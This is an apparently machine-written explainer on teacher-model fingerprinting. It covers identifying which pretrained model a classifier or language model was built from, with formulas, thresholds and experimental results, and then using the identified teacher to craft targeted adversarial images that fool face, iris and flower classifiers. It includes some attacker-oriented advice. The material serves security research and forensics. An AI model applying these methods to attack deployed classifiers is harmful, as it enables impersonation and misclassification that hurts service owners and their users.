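# Teacher model fingerprinting: how tracing a model's origin serves attackers and investigators

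## Teachers, students and what an outsider can see

Teacher model fingerprinting means working out which existing AI model (the teacher) a developer used to build a new one (the student). Few developers train a model from scratch, because training a strong one takes more data and computing power than most of them have, and many finished models are free to download. A company can run a product on a student model without disclosing the teacher, but an outsider can sometimes identify the teacher just by using the product. Security researchers studied the problem in image classifiers in 2018 and 2021. It now also arises for language models, which developers have adapted into hundreds of thousands of new versions.

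### How a network reaches an answer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own stored numbers (its weights) and passes the result to the next layer. If the input is a photograph, the first list holds the colour values of its pixels. Early layers pick out edges and textures, while deeper ones respond to complex patterns or whole objects. The numbers the middle layers produce are the network's features, a kind of description of the photograph. The last layer turns the features into a score for every possible label, perhaps 0.81 for "dog", 0.15 for "wolf" and 0.04 for "cat", and the label with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come out right on a large set of examples.

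Language models work similarly. The input is text, and the final scores are probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In a plain chain, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) concluded from this, in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, that if two inputs produce exactly the same numbers at some layer, the network must give them the same answer, whatever the later layers contain. Somebody who knows a network's early layers can therefore predict something about its behaviour even when the later layers are secret, and fingerprinting uses this.

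### Ways to build a student

Transfer learning reuses a trained network for a new task, mainly to save data and computing time. Wang and colleagues cite Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer image model that took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors to train. Someone who wants to sort flowers by species can skip most of that training, since a network that already detects edges and shapes will detect them in flowers. In a small test, they built a student model from VGG-Face, an existing face recognition model, to recognise 65 people from only ten pictures each. The student reached 93.47% accuracy, while a network of the same design that started from random weights did little better than guessing.

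In their recipe, the developer copies all of the teacher's N layers except the last, and adds a new last layer with one output for each label in the new task. The developer then trains the result on their own data with the first K layers frozen, so their weights don't change. A larger K preserves more of the teacher's weights.

With K = N − 1, every copied layer stays frozen and only the new last layer is trained, so the student uses the teacher's features unchanged. This option takes the least compute and suits a task close to the teacher's own. Wang and colleagues trained their best face recognition student this way, reaching 98.55% accuracy with a larger training set.

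A developer with more data and a task less similar to the teacher's can choose a smaller K. The student keeps the layers up to K unchanged, while the copied layers above them start with the teacher's weights but change during training.

With K = 0, training can change every weight, and the teacher supplies only a starting point. Wang and colleagues consider this appropriate when the new task differs a lot from the old one. Fine-tuning means training some or all of the copied weights further. It alters the teacher's features but does not necessarily remove them. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) assume that a slightly fine-tuned student still computes roughly the same features as its teacher. Heavy retraining can break that assumption.

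For language models, the teacher is usually called the base model, and there are more ways to adapt it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, distinguish several kinds of derived model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Besides fine-tunes, there are adapters, which add a small set of newly trained weights to the base model; quantizations, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware; and merges, which combine several models into one. All of these retain the parent's weights in some form.

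In distillation, the developer sends inputs to the teacher, collects the outputs and trains the student to reproduce them, without copying any weights. The two networks can have quite different designs, and the developer only needs to be able to query the teacher, so a closed commercial model can serve as one. The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the inputs the developer sent, including any mistakes and habits that appear in the answers. An outsider has no copied layer to look for, which is one reason disputes over distillation are hard to settle.

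### What comes back from a query

Wang and colleagues assume that the outsider can download the teacher and inspect every weight, but can only send inputs to the student and see its outputs. This limited access to the student is called black-box access. The amount of information it provides varies considerably, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases for a classifier.

A service reveals the most when it returns the exact scores, which are 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 in the example above. A more cautious provider keeps the same top label but adds some noise to the scores, which makes it harder to infer things about the training data. The strictest provider returns only the top label, "dog".

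A technique that needs only the top label works in all three cases, because anyone who has the scores can read the label off them. Chen and colleagues therefore designed theirs for the strictest case, whereas the earlier technique of Wang and colleagues needs the scores. However, a label carries little information. It gives at most one bit if the classifier has two possible labels, and at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, if it has a hundred. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the evidence for a teacher was generally stronger when the student had more possible labels.

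A chatbot returns generated text, which is longer than a label but harder to compare between models. The system usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies, and the company may have put instructions or filters between the user and the model. Some services also report token probabilities, often only for the few most likely tokens. These are equivalent to a classifier's scores, and they let an outsider compare two models without relying on differences in sampled text.

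Investigators have the fullest access when they have the student's weights, which they can compare directly with the teacher's without querying the student. They can get the weights if a developer publishes a student without naming its teacher, or if someone with legal authority obtains the files.

### Picking from a list, or answering "none of these"

Whatever their level of access, investigators can compare the student only with the teachers they have, which make up the candidate set. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has gathered most of the likely teachers from public sources, such as the collection that comes with PyTorch, a popular programming framework for neural networks.

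If the true teacher is certain to be in the set of candidates, an outsider can test every candidate and choose the one that fits best. Chen and colleagues built 126 students from seven teachers, and the best fit was the true teacher every time. Two of the seven were versions of AlexNet, an older image model, that had the same architecture but were trained by different organisations. The test could therefore distinguish models with the same architecture but different weights, which matters if the aim is to show that one model came from another and doesn't just resemble it.

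Multiple choice always names a teacher, even when the student's real teacher is not among the candidates or its developer trained it from scratch. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum degree of fit, below which the answer is "none of these". Their method correctly gave that answer for 13 of 18 students of GoogLeNet, a teacher they had left out of the candidate set, and for 31 of 36 models trained from scratch.

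So the method made a false attribution in 10 of 54 cases, naming a teacher that the model never had, even though it had scored 126 out of 126 on the easier question. For most of the remaining analysis, Chen and colleagues return to complete candidate sets, which they note earlier work commonly assumes. Researchers who reconstruct whole families of language models can rely on a similar assumption. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats a family as a tree, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing. The first assumption fails when a model is made by merging several others, and the second fails when a company keeps an intermediate version private.

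### Why attackers and investigators want the same thing

Chen and colleagues describe their technique as an attack, and also propose it as a forensic tool.

Identifying the teacher helps an attacker mount further attacks on the student. The attacker can download the teacher and so obtain most of the weights that the student inherited. They can then use the copied layers to design inputs that the student will misclassify, to test whether a particular record was in the student's training data, or to train a copy of the student from its answers (model stealing). Chen and colleagues also count the exposure itself as a harm, because choosing a good teacher takes engineering effort and a company may want to keep the choice confidential.

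In forensic use, investigators start with a known teacher model and look for students built from it. The teacher's owner may object to students that classify weapons, for example, and want to know who has built one anyway. Or someone may have published a teacher with a hidden flaw, and users of other products need to know whether those products inherited it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a third party could offer this tracing as a service, to be used alongside watermarks. These are marks that owners embed in their models, and attackers have learned to break them.

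The same technique works for attackers and investigators because both want to know which teacher a student came from, and both can query the student but can't expect help from its owner. The test inputs depend only on the teacher, so an attacker or the teacher's owner can reuse them on many students. A company that hides its student's teacher from attackers therefore also hides it from the teacher's owner.

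An attacker who guesses the wrong teacher loses some time and tries the next one, but an investigator who makes the same mistake may accuse a company of something it did not do. An error rate that an attacker would accept can therefore be too high to support an accusation.

### The scale of reuse

Seven candidate teachers were enough for a sensible experiment in 2021. At the end of July 2026, Hugging Face held 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. These figures come from the site's own summer report, as cited in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Nobody can test millions of candidates against every student, but 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of the downloads. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that US organisations released in those seven months were adaptations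 of Chinese ones.

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the biggest single source of derived models. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, cites the Hugging Face report's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, against 82,506 for Google's models, with about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* pointed out the gap, which may partly reflect different counting rules. An earlier Hugging Face article, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, counted over 113,000 models with Qwen as their base but over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag. Alibaba also runs its own distribution site. The figure of 151,448 is safer to use than Alibaba's because it comes from the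 platform that hosts the models.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) looked at the share of new derivatives instead. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and a parent among the roughly 1,500 prominent models they track. Someone who answered "Qwen" for every new derivative in the February 2026 count, without running any test, would have been right about two times in three. To be informative, a fingerprint therefore has to identify the specific Qwen model, and Alibaba has released more than 460.

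Some students become teachers themselves. Laufer and colleagues traced the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and found 147 models over five generations. The original had eighteen direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. A teacher and all the models derived from it, directly or through other students, form a lineage. A fifth-generation model therefore has several teachers, and a hidden flaw could have entered at any step along the way.

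All of these counts depend on what uploaders declare about their models, and the declarations are patchy. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that Hugging Face's records often lack details such as derivations, and paid trained annotators to collect them by hand for 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. They also found that the licence had changed in about 15% of some 320,000 parent-and-child pairs, usually towards fewer restrictions. For instance, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the original agreement, yet when the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a condition. These pairs cover only models with a declared parent.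 A student that a company offers only through a paid service does not appear in the public records, and its answers may be the only evidence of where it came from.

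## How a student's answers reveal its teacher

Wang et al. and Chen et al. test where a classifier came from by using images computed from a candidate teacher's weights. These images have an odd effect on the candidate's features but usually not on those of other networks, so a student that inherited the features should show the same effect. Ordinary photographs are a poor test because any two competent networks will label a clear picture of a dog "dog".

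### An image that cancels the features

The method of Wang and colleagues applies to a student whose developer froze all the copied layers and trained only a new last one. Given an image x, the copied layers produce a list of features, T(x), and the last layer turns that list into one score per label:

S(x) = W·T(x) + B

W holds the last layer's weights, which determine how much each feature counts for or against each label. B is the bias, a fixed number for each label that the layer adds regardless of the image. An outsider knows neither W nor B, since both come from the developer's own training. But anyone can download T, which is the teacher without its last layer.

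The attacker looks for an image that makes every feature in T(x) zero. W·T(x) is then zero for any W, so the student returns only B. To find one, the attacker runs a starting image through the teacher, measures how far its features are from zero, changes the pixels slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats. This works because the attacker can use the teacher's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the features.

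An outsider who has never seen B can still recognise it, because the biases of different labels tend to be nearly equal. The student converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and nearly equal scores become nearly equal probabilities. A classifier for 17 kinds of flower would then give each kind about 6%, whereas for a photograph of a tulip it would normally give one label a much higher probability than the rest.

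Wang and colleagues measure this evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe how unequally people share wealth. For c labels with probabilities p₁ to p_c, the standard formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2c

where i and j each run over all the labels. G is 0 when every label has the same probability. When one label has all of it, G is (c − 1)/c, so the highest possible value for 17 labels is 0.941.

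They first checked that biases are even, using seven students, each from a different teacher: one recognised faces, one recognised irises, and five sorted the same 17 kinds of flower. When they directly set the features inside each student to zero, the Gini coefficient stayed below 0.011. With 100 ordinary test images per student, it ranged from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. That median is the highest value a classifier with 17 labels can reach, so students typically put almost all the probability on one label.

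For the test, the researchers made ten fingerprint images for each candidate teacher, sent them to every student and averaged the results. The coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was the true teacher and at least 0.443 when it wasn't. The researchers suggest a cut-off of 0.1. The method also separated two releases of Google's InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights. The coefficient was below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

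Wang and colleagues also built students by following the public tutorials of three popular machine learning tools, to see what an ordinary user would get. Google's tutorial froze the copied layers by default. The true teacher gave 0.061 on that student, and every other candidate gave more than 0.4. Microsoft's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning, so the researchers switched to the frozen setting. The true teacher gave 0.0045 on that student and 0.004 on the PyTorch student, which also had frozen layers.

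That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the PyTorch tutorial's classifier has only two labels, ants and bees. With two labels, the coefficient can't exceed 0.5, and any split closer than 60 to 40 falls below the 0.1 cut-off. A student of a different teacher could therefore pass just by giving the two labels similar probabilities for the image.

The method needs scores because, if the service returned only the top label, the outsider would learn which label has the largest bias but not how much larger it is than the others.

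The method needs frozen layers because the image is made to cancel the teacher's features, so the student must compute the same features. Once training has changed the copied layers, the image no longer produces zeros, and W·T(x) affects the scores again. Wang and colleagues tried their images on a traffic sign classifier with the first 10 of 16 layers frozen, and on a flower classifier with none frozen. The coefficient never fell below 0.839. A high value for every candidate can therefore mean either that the true teacher is missing from the candidate set or that the developer trained more than the last layer.

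### Two images with the same features

Chen and colleagues get around the need for scores by comparing the student's answers with each other. They take a photograph x and compute a second image, x′, that has almost the same features in the candidate teacher. If F stands for the teacher's feature layers, then

x′ = argmin over z of ‖F(z) − F(x)‖₂, with every pixel value of z between 0 and 255

x′ is the image z whose features are closest to those of the photograph, as measured by ‖·‖₂, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Writing z as 255/2 · (tanh(w) + 1) keeps its pixels between 0 and 255 for any value of w, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

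The search starts from w = 0, a uniform grey image, and takes 30,000 small steps with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. The result usually looks like an abstract noisy pattern, even though the teacher's deep layers respond to it much as they do to the photograph. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers makes the match slightly worse, so the attacker checks that the teacher still gives both images the same top label, and makes a new x′ if it doesn't.

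The photograph and the computed image form a fingerprinting pair. A student with the same feature layers passes nearly the same list of numbers to its new layers for both images, so it will probably give them the same label. Any shared label counts as a match, even a wrong one. For example, a student trained only to classify birds may label both images "heron" when the photograph shows an aeroplane. There is no particular reason for a student of another teacher to give a photograph and a noisy pattern the same label.

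Transfer learning can replace the teacher's labels with new ones, which leaves an owner with no expected answers to check. Fingerprinting pairs avoid this difficulty because they need no expected answer. *FIT-Print* (2025), which is about how owners can prove that a model is theirs, still calls the detection of transfer-learned models an open problem and excludes them from its tests that use only top labels. Chen and colleagues' success doesn't solve that problem, because they mostly choose the best of seven known candidates, which is easier than proving one owner's claim.

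### From matches to a verdict

The attacker sends N pairs for each candidate and calculates the matching proportion:

P = number of pairs with two equal labels / N

The candidate with the highest P is the best guess, unless that P falls below the threshold for "none of these". A student that chose among c labels at random would match on 1/c of the pairs, so Chen and colleagues set the threshold higher, starting from 1.5/c. With 100 labels, this is only 0.015, which almost any candidate would pass.

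They therefore looked for a second limit by experiment. They trained five students per candidate teacher to recognise items of clothing, repeatedly drew about half of the candidates at random, and counted how often each possible threshold led them to accept the right teacher or a wrong one. A value of 0.3 worked well, so the final rule became max(1.5/c, 0.3). The first term matters only for students with fewer than five labels, such as a student with two labels, whose threshold is 0.75.

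A winner with P = 0.74 is more convincing if the runner-up has 0.28 than if it has 0.70. Chen and colleagues express this with the eccentricity, a measure that they took from research on identifying people in anonymised social networks:

E = (highest P − second-highest P) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the candidates' matching proportions. They use it to describe how clear a result is, and set no minimum.

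Related teachers can be hard to tell apart when the student has few labels. VGG16 and VGG19 are two sizes of the same design. Chen and colleagues built three students from VGG16 to classify images as dogs or cats. These students gave matching answers on 66%, 76% and 86% of the pairs made for VGG19, the wrong teacher. Three other VGG16 students, with 100 labels each, gave matching answers on only 13%, 4% and 8% of the VGG19 pairs.

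### Matches that carry no information

If a classifier gives every image the same label, every pair made for every candidate teacher will match, so the matching proportion will be 1 for all of them and won't help identify the teacher. Real students can come close to this. One student that read handwritten digits came from VGG19 but matched on 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a student can't recognise most of the test images, especially the computed ones, and so gives many of them the same label whatever their features.

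To fix this, they take all the matching pairs and throw out those with the most frequent label. The remaining pairs form the supporting set. They accept a result only if this set contains at least seven matches.

They get the number seven by assuming that the student is a random classifier, which divides all possible images among its labels without regard to their content. At most one label can cover more than half of the images, so every label except the most common one has a probability of at most 1/2. The probability of K matches on such labels is therefore at most (1/2)^K. For a significance level α, the supporting set must contain at least log₂(1/α) matches, rounded up. With α = 0.01, that gives seven, since (1/2)⁷ is 0.0078 and (1/2)⁶ is 0.0156.

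A student with ten labels needs at least eight matches to pass, seven in the supporting set and one with the discarded label. A student with two labels needs at least 14, because the discarded label must be at least as frequent as the remaining label.

The proof is weaker than "a significance of 0.01" suggests, because it limits only the probability of one particular sequence of answers. The test accepts any seven supporting matches, and there are about 100 million ways to choose seven pairs out of 50. By direct calculation, a random classifier with ten equally common labels has about a 4% chance of reaching seven supporting matches on a given candidate's 50 pairs and about a 60% chance on 100 pairs, so the test gets easier to pass by luck as pairs are added. The 0.3 threshold gives some protection, because such a classifier would match on only about 10% of its pairs.

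Even a valid rejection would show only that the student isn't a random classifier, which is also true of a student of the wrong teacher. The test therefore can't establish that the best candidate is the true teacher, but it is useful for discarding results that rest on one overused label.

Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniReFP*, tackle false matches earlier, when they make the images. They use groups of ten images instead of pairs, and adjust each group so that the owner's model responds alike to all ten while the answers of separately trained models are pushed apart. The optimisation of Chen and colleagues has no term that discourages unrelated networks from matching too.

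### A worked example with invented answers

Suppose a website identifies ten kinds of bird and returns only the name, and an investigator has seven candidate teachers, listed in the table below. The investigator makes 50 pairs of images for each candidate and sends every image to the website, which takes 2 × 50 × 7 = 700 queries. The website's answers in this example are invented.

| Candidate teacher | Matches out of 50 (invented) | Matching proportion |
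|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 37 | 0.74 |
| VGG19 | 14 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, from PyTorch | 8 | 0.16 |
| AlexNet, from PyTorchCV | 7 | 0.14 |
| DenseNet121 | 7 | 0.14 |
| ResNet18 | 6 | 0.12 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 | 0.10 |

VGG16 has the highest proportion, 0.74, which is well above the threshold for ten labels, max(0.15, 0.3) = 0.3. The seven proportions have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the eccentricity is (0.74 − 0.28) / 0.21, or about 2.2.

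The investigator then looks at the 37 matching answers for VGG16. The website answered "gull" for 15 of these pairs, "owl" for nine, "heron" for seven and "wren" for six. Without the "gull" answers, 22 matches remain, more than the seven required, so the investigator accepts VGG16 as the best explanation among the seven candidates.

If 33 of the 37 matches had been "gull", the matching proportion would still have been 0.74, but the supporting set would have contained only four matches. The investigator would then have to send more pairs or leave the question open.

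### How many pairs it takes

Chen and colleagues trained 126 students, one for each combination of the seven teachers, six tasks and three designs for the newly trained layers. The tasks ranged from classifying pictures as dogs or cats to sorting them into 100 classes. In the main experiments, all the copied layers stayed frozen, and the true teacher was always among the candidates. The table shows how many of the 126 students had their true teacher as the best candidate.

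| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct, pairs from photographs | Of these, passed the supporting-set test | Correct, pairs from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 (39.7%) | 0 | 25 (19.8%) |
| 2 | 28 | 77 (61.1%) | 0 | 37 (29.4%) |
| 5 | 70 | 106 (84.1%) | 0 | 53 (42.1%) |
| 10 | 140 | 120 (95.2%) | 32 | 64 (50.8%) |
| 20 | 280 | 123 (97.6%) | 97 | 72 (57.1%) |
| 50 | 700 | 126 (100%) | 125 | 79 (62.7%) |
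| 100 | 1,400 | 126 (100%) | 126 | 82 (65.1%) |

Guessing among seven candidates would be right about 14% of the time, so even one pair per candidate helps. Ten pairs per candidate are enough for 95% accuracy and take 140 queries. But only 32 of those 120 correct answers passed the supporting-set test, so someone who needs more than a good guess has to make more queries. Passing is impossible with one, two or five pairs, because a student with ten labels needs at least eight matches.

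Every answer that passed the test was correct. This is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the 1% significance level, because every student tested came from one of the candidate teachers.

The last column shows accuracy when the attacker has no photographs and starts from images of random pixels. It rises slowly and reaches only 65.1% with 100 pairs. Chen and colleagues found that a student often puts all such images under one label, so most of the matches carry no information. In this setting, the supporting-set test accepted 41 of the 126 answers, all of them correct, and left 85 undecided, of which 44 were wrong.

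Images that resemble the student's own training data work best. Pairs made from handwritten digits identified the teacher of every digit classifier, though their accuracy across all six tasks was 96.0%. An investigator who knows what a service is for should therefore start with images suited to that purpose. The main results didn't depend on this resemblance, since they used images from a general public collection unrelated to the students' tasks.

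Chen and colleagues also compared their method with the earlier one under conditions that suit the earlier method, where scores were available and the students had frozen features and a single new layer. Over 42 students, their method became competitive once it used more than ten pairs per candidate. Access to scores therefore reduces the number of queries needed, but an outsider who sees only labels can compensate with a modest number of extra images.

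A perfect result on 126 students also depends on which students the researchers chose to build. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) examined how researchers evaluate fingerprinting schemes for image classifiers and found that a simple baseline performed about as well as much more complex published methods, so high scores on such benchmarks may partly reflect easy comparisons. Seven well-known teachers with frozen layers are a fairly easy case too, although the two versions of AlexNet made it somewhat harder.

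### When the teacher's weights are unavailable

Both methods need the candidate's weights to compute their images. Some companies sell a feature extractor only as an online service that takes an image and returns its features. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, showed that this access is enough to make matching images. They make a small random change to an image, and separately the opposite change, and see which version brings the features closer to the target. They combine many such trials to estimate how to adjust the pixels.

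Making 50 images for one candidate this way took a million queries. For each image, they tried 100 directions at each of 100 steps, with two queries per direction. They estimate the cost at about $100 per candidate at commercial prices. These queries go to the candidate's provider, so the student's owner sees only the finished images.

Fu and colleagues tested their method on 18 classifiers, built from six frozen feature extractors and three image datasets. One of the extractors was CLIP ViT-L/14, an OpenAI model more recent than the teachers in the earlier studies. The method identified the extractor in 16 cases and returned "none" in the other two. In a further test, it correctly identified which of seven candidate CLIP models is used in LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images.

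They accept a candidate if its score is the only one more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all the candidates, rather than setting a fixed threshold for the matching proportion. This rule can make weak evidence look strong. For the CLIP student that sorted 101 kinds of food, one of CLIP's 50 images matched and no other candidate had any matches. That single match put CLIP 2.04 standard deviations above the average, the highest value possible with six candidates. The identification was correct, but it could easily have been luck, because a student that picked among 101 labels at random would produce at least one match in 50 about 39% of the time. Six of the 16 correct identifications had matching proportions below 0.3, the usual threshold of Chen and colleagues.

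### When the developer keeps less of the teacher

A developer doesn't have to keep all of the teacher's feature layers. Chen and colleagues divided each network into blocks, separated by the layers that shrink the image, and built two new sets of 126 students, one without the teacher's last block and one without its last two. They assumed the attacker didn't know how many blocks remained and so had to make pairs for each possible depth. Accuracy was still 100% with one block removed, but fell to 65.9% (83 of 126) with two removed.

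Most image networks detect similar edges and textures in their early layers. The deep layers depend more on a teacher's own training data, so removing them removes much of what distinguishes that teacher from others.

Another problem is that shallow features preserve so much visual detail that a computed image can match them only by looking like the original photograph. In one example, an aeroplane was still visible in the images made from early blocks, while those from late blocks looked like noise. Any classifier will often give two pictures of an aeroplane the same label, so the wrong candidates get matches too.

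Chen and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning the method tolerates by fine-tuning the last one to five blocks. Accuracy generally fell as more parameters changed, but the learning rate also mattered. When they fine-tuned four or five blocks, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, and accuracy sometimes rose again. The number of blocks a developer fine-tunes is therefore a poor guide to how much of the fingerprint survives.

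After fine-tuning, the eccentricity dropped sharply for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, so the right candidate stood out less. The drop was smaller for AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. Chen and colleagues noticed that only the first three of these six models contain batch normalisation layers.

A batch normalisation layer keeps the numbers inside a network on a common scale. For each feature, it stores an average and a spread computed from the training images, then subtracts the average from the feature's value and divides the result by the spread. During fine-tuning, the stored values gradually move towards those of the new images. Suppose a feature has a raw value of 6. With an average of 4 and a spread of 2, the layer outputs (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If the new images bring the average down to 2 and the spread to 1, it outputs (6 − 2)/1 = 4. The student can therefore produce quite different features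 from the teacher even if the rest of its weights have barely changed, and two images that matched in the teacher may no longer match in the student.

This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues offer it only as a potential cause. They did not compare the same network with and without batch normalisation, and the three affected teachers differ from the other three in other ways too.

A more recent result suggests that batch normalisation need not destroy a fingerprint. Geng and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 classifier a new final part and fine-tuned it either to draw boxes around objects or to label every pixel. For each combination of tasks, they compared 50 students with 50 independently trained models. Using their images, they could rank students above independent models almost without error when the original model was a classifier. In all 18 combinations, including those that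 started from other kinds of model, a randomly chosen student outscored a randomly chosen independent model at least 80% of the time, and in 13 of them at least 97% of the time. However, the students used the same image collection and classes as the original model, so the stored averages were likely to change less than in a student that learned to sort a new kind of image.

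## Using the teacher to make the student misclassify

An attacker who has identified a student's teacher can use the teacher's weights to find adversarial examples, which are images that the student will misclassify. These are usually ordinary photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, for instance to pass as a particular employee at a door with face recognition. An untargeted attack succeeds if the student gives any wrong label.

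Anyone who has a classifier's weights can usually find adversarial examples for it, because they can use the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the scores. An attacker with only black-box access has to discover this by trial and error, which often takes thousands of queries. If the attacker knows the teacher, they can instead do the calculations on the teacher and send only the finished image to the student.

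### The attacker's argument

The attack rests on four premises:

1. The attacker can identify the student's teacher.
2. The attacker has the teacher's weights.
3. The student still computes the teacher's features.
4. An image that imitates the features of another image gets the other image's label.

If all four are true, an attacker can alter a photograph of one person until the features the teacher extracts from it match those of a second person, and the student will classify the photograph as the second person. The attacker doesn't need the student's weights or its training data.

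Identification works well when the copied layers stayed frozen and the teacher is among the candidates. The attacker also doesn't need to be certain which teacher was used. If three candidates remain, the attacker can prepare an image for each.

Attackers can get the weights of most popular teachers because the developers publish them. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping a teacher private would not help much, since an attacker could pose as a customer who wants to build a student. Even without the weights, an attacker can make images with chosen features by querying a service that returns only features.

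Whether the last two premises hold depends on how the developer trained the student and how closely one image can imitate another, both of which need to be tested by experiment.

### Imitating another image's features

The attacker starts with two photographs, a source x and a target y. The source is the picture they want the student to misclassify, and the target belongs to the class they want it to land in. Wang and colleagues state the attack as an optimisation problem:

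x′ = argmin over z of ‖T(z) − T(y)‖₂, with d(z, x) < P

T(z) is the list of features that the teacher computes for an image z at a chosen layer. Among images that still look like the source, the attacker looks for the one whose features are closest to the target's. The function d measures how different two images look, and P, the perturbation budget, is the largest difference allowed.

This search is nearly the same as the one that produces a fingerprinting pair, but the resulting image must also look like the original photograph, so its features usually can't match the target's exactly.

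For d, the researchers used DSSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. It ranges from 0, for identical images, to 1. They preferred it to adding up the pixel changes because that simpler measure allowed visible, tattoo-like marks on people's faces. With a budget of 0.003 for faces, the researchers could not see the changes, but they did not report a test with other viewers.

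The fourth premise is certain if the match is perfect, because the student's later layers then receive identical numbers for both images. For an imperfect match, the outcome depends on what remains. In a student with one new layer, the scores are S(x) = W·T(x) + B, so the biases cancel when we compare the altered image with the target:

S(x′) − S(y) = W·(T(x′) − T(y))

A near match is enough when the student is confident about the target photograph. Suppose the target person's score is 5 higher than the next highest. If the remaining difference in features changes each score by at most 2, the lead shrinks by at most 4 and the label stays the same. The attacker doesn't know W and can't check this in advance, but matching the features as closely as possible improves the odds whatever W is.

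### How the student's training changes the result

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four students, each trained with the best method they had found for its task. For each student, they drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images and counted how often the student gave the altered source image the target's label. For the untargeted attack, they gave each source image five possible targets and kept the one whose features they could imitate most closely.

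| Student | Teacher | Labels | Copied layers | Targeted success | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 65 | all frozen | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 1,000 | all frozen | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 43 | first 10 frozen | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | 102 | none frozen | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The first two results are strong, because an attack that produced random labels would succeed about 1.5% of the time on faces and 0.1% on irises. The random pairing also made the task harder, since the attacker often had to make a photograph of an actor mimic one of an actress with different lighting, hair and skin tone. For flowers, the targeted attack did no better than picking one of the 102 labels at random, which would succeed about 1% of the time.

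The researchers conclude that success depends on the training method. The table alone can't prove this, since the students also differ in task, teacher and budget. A smaller budget doesn't explain the weaker results, though, because the flower images had the same budget as the faces and the traffic signs had a larger one (the paper gives it as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another).

Better evidence comes from attacking the same student at different layers. For traffic signs, the attack succeeded most often when it imitated features at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Success fell at deeper layers, where the student's weights differed from the teacher's, and at shallower layers, where features are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture. For the fully fine-tuned flower student, success was low at every layer.

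The depth of the imitated layer affects the attack's success even when all the copied layers are frozen. Against the face student, imitation at layer 13 or deeper succeeded at least 88.4% of the time, but at layer 10 or shallower it succeeded only about 1% of the time. An attacker should therefore start with the deepest copied layer and, if that fails, move to shallower layers, testing a few images at each.

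The 100% for irises in the last column is not evidence of imitation. The untargeted attack on that student worked almost every time whichever layer the attacker chose, because the classifier is so sensitive that nearly any small disturbance misleads it. The targeted attack's 95.9% is better evidence, because noise would rarely produce one chosen label out of a thousand.

Students with frozen layers are common for practical reasons. When the researchers cut the face training set from 90 to 50 pictures per person, a student with all its copied layers frozen still reached 97.69% accuracy, while one with two fewer frozen layers reached only 19.1%. A developer with little data may have no good alternative to freezing every copied layer, even though this leaves the student most exposed to attack.

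### From an unknown student to a chosen label

In those tests the attacker already knew the teacher. Wang and colleagues also tested the full attack on the students they had built from the Google, Microsoft and PyTorch tutorials, first identifying each student's teacher and then using it to attack the student. The table also includes a fourth student, which they fully fine-tuned.

| Tutorial | Labels | Copied layers | Budget P | Targeted success |
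|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | 5 flowers | frozen | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | 102 flowers | frozen | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ants, bees | frozen | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ants, bees | fine-tuned | 0.001 | 87.4% |

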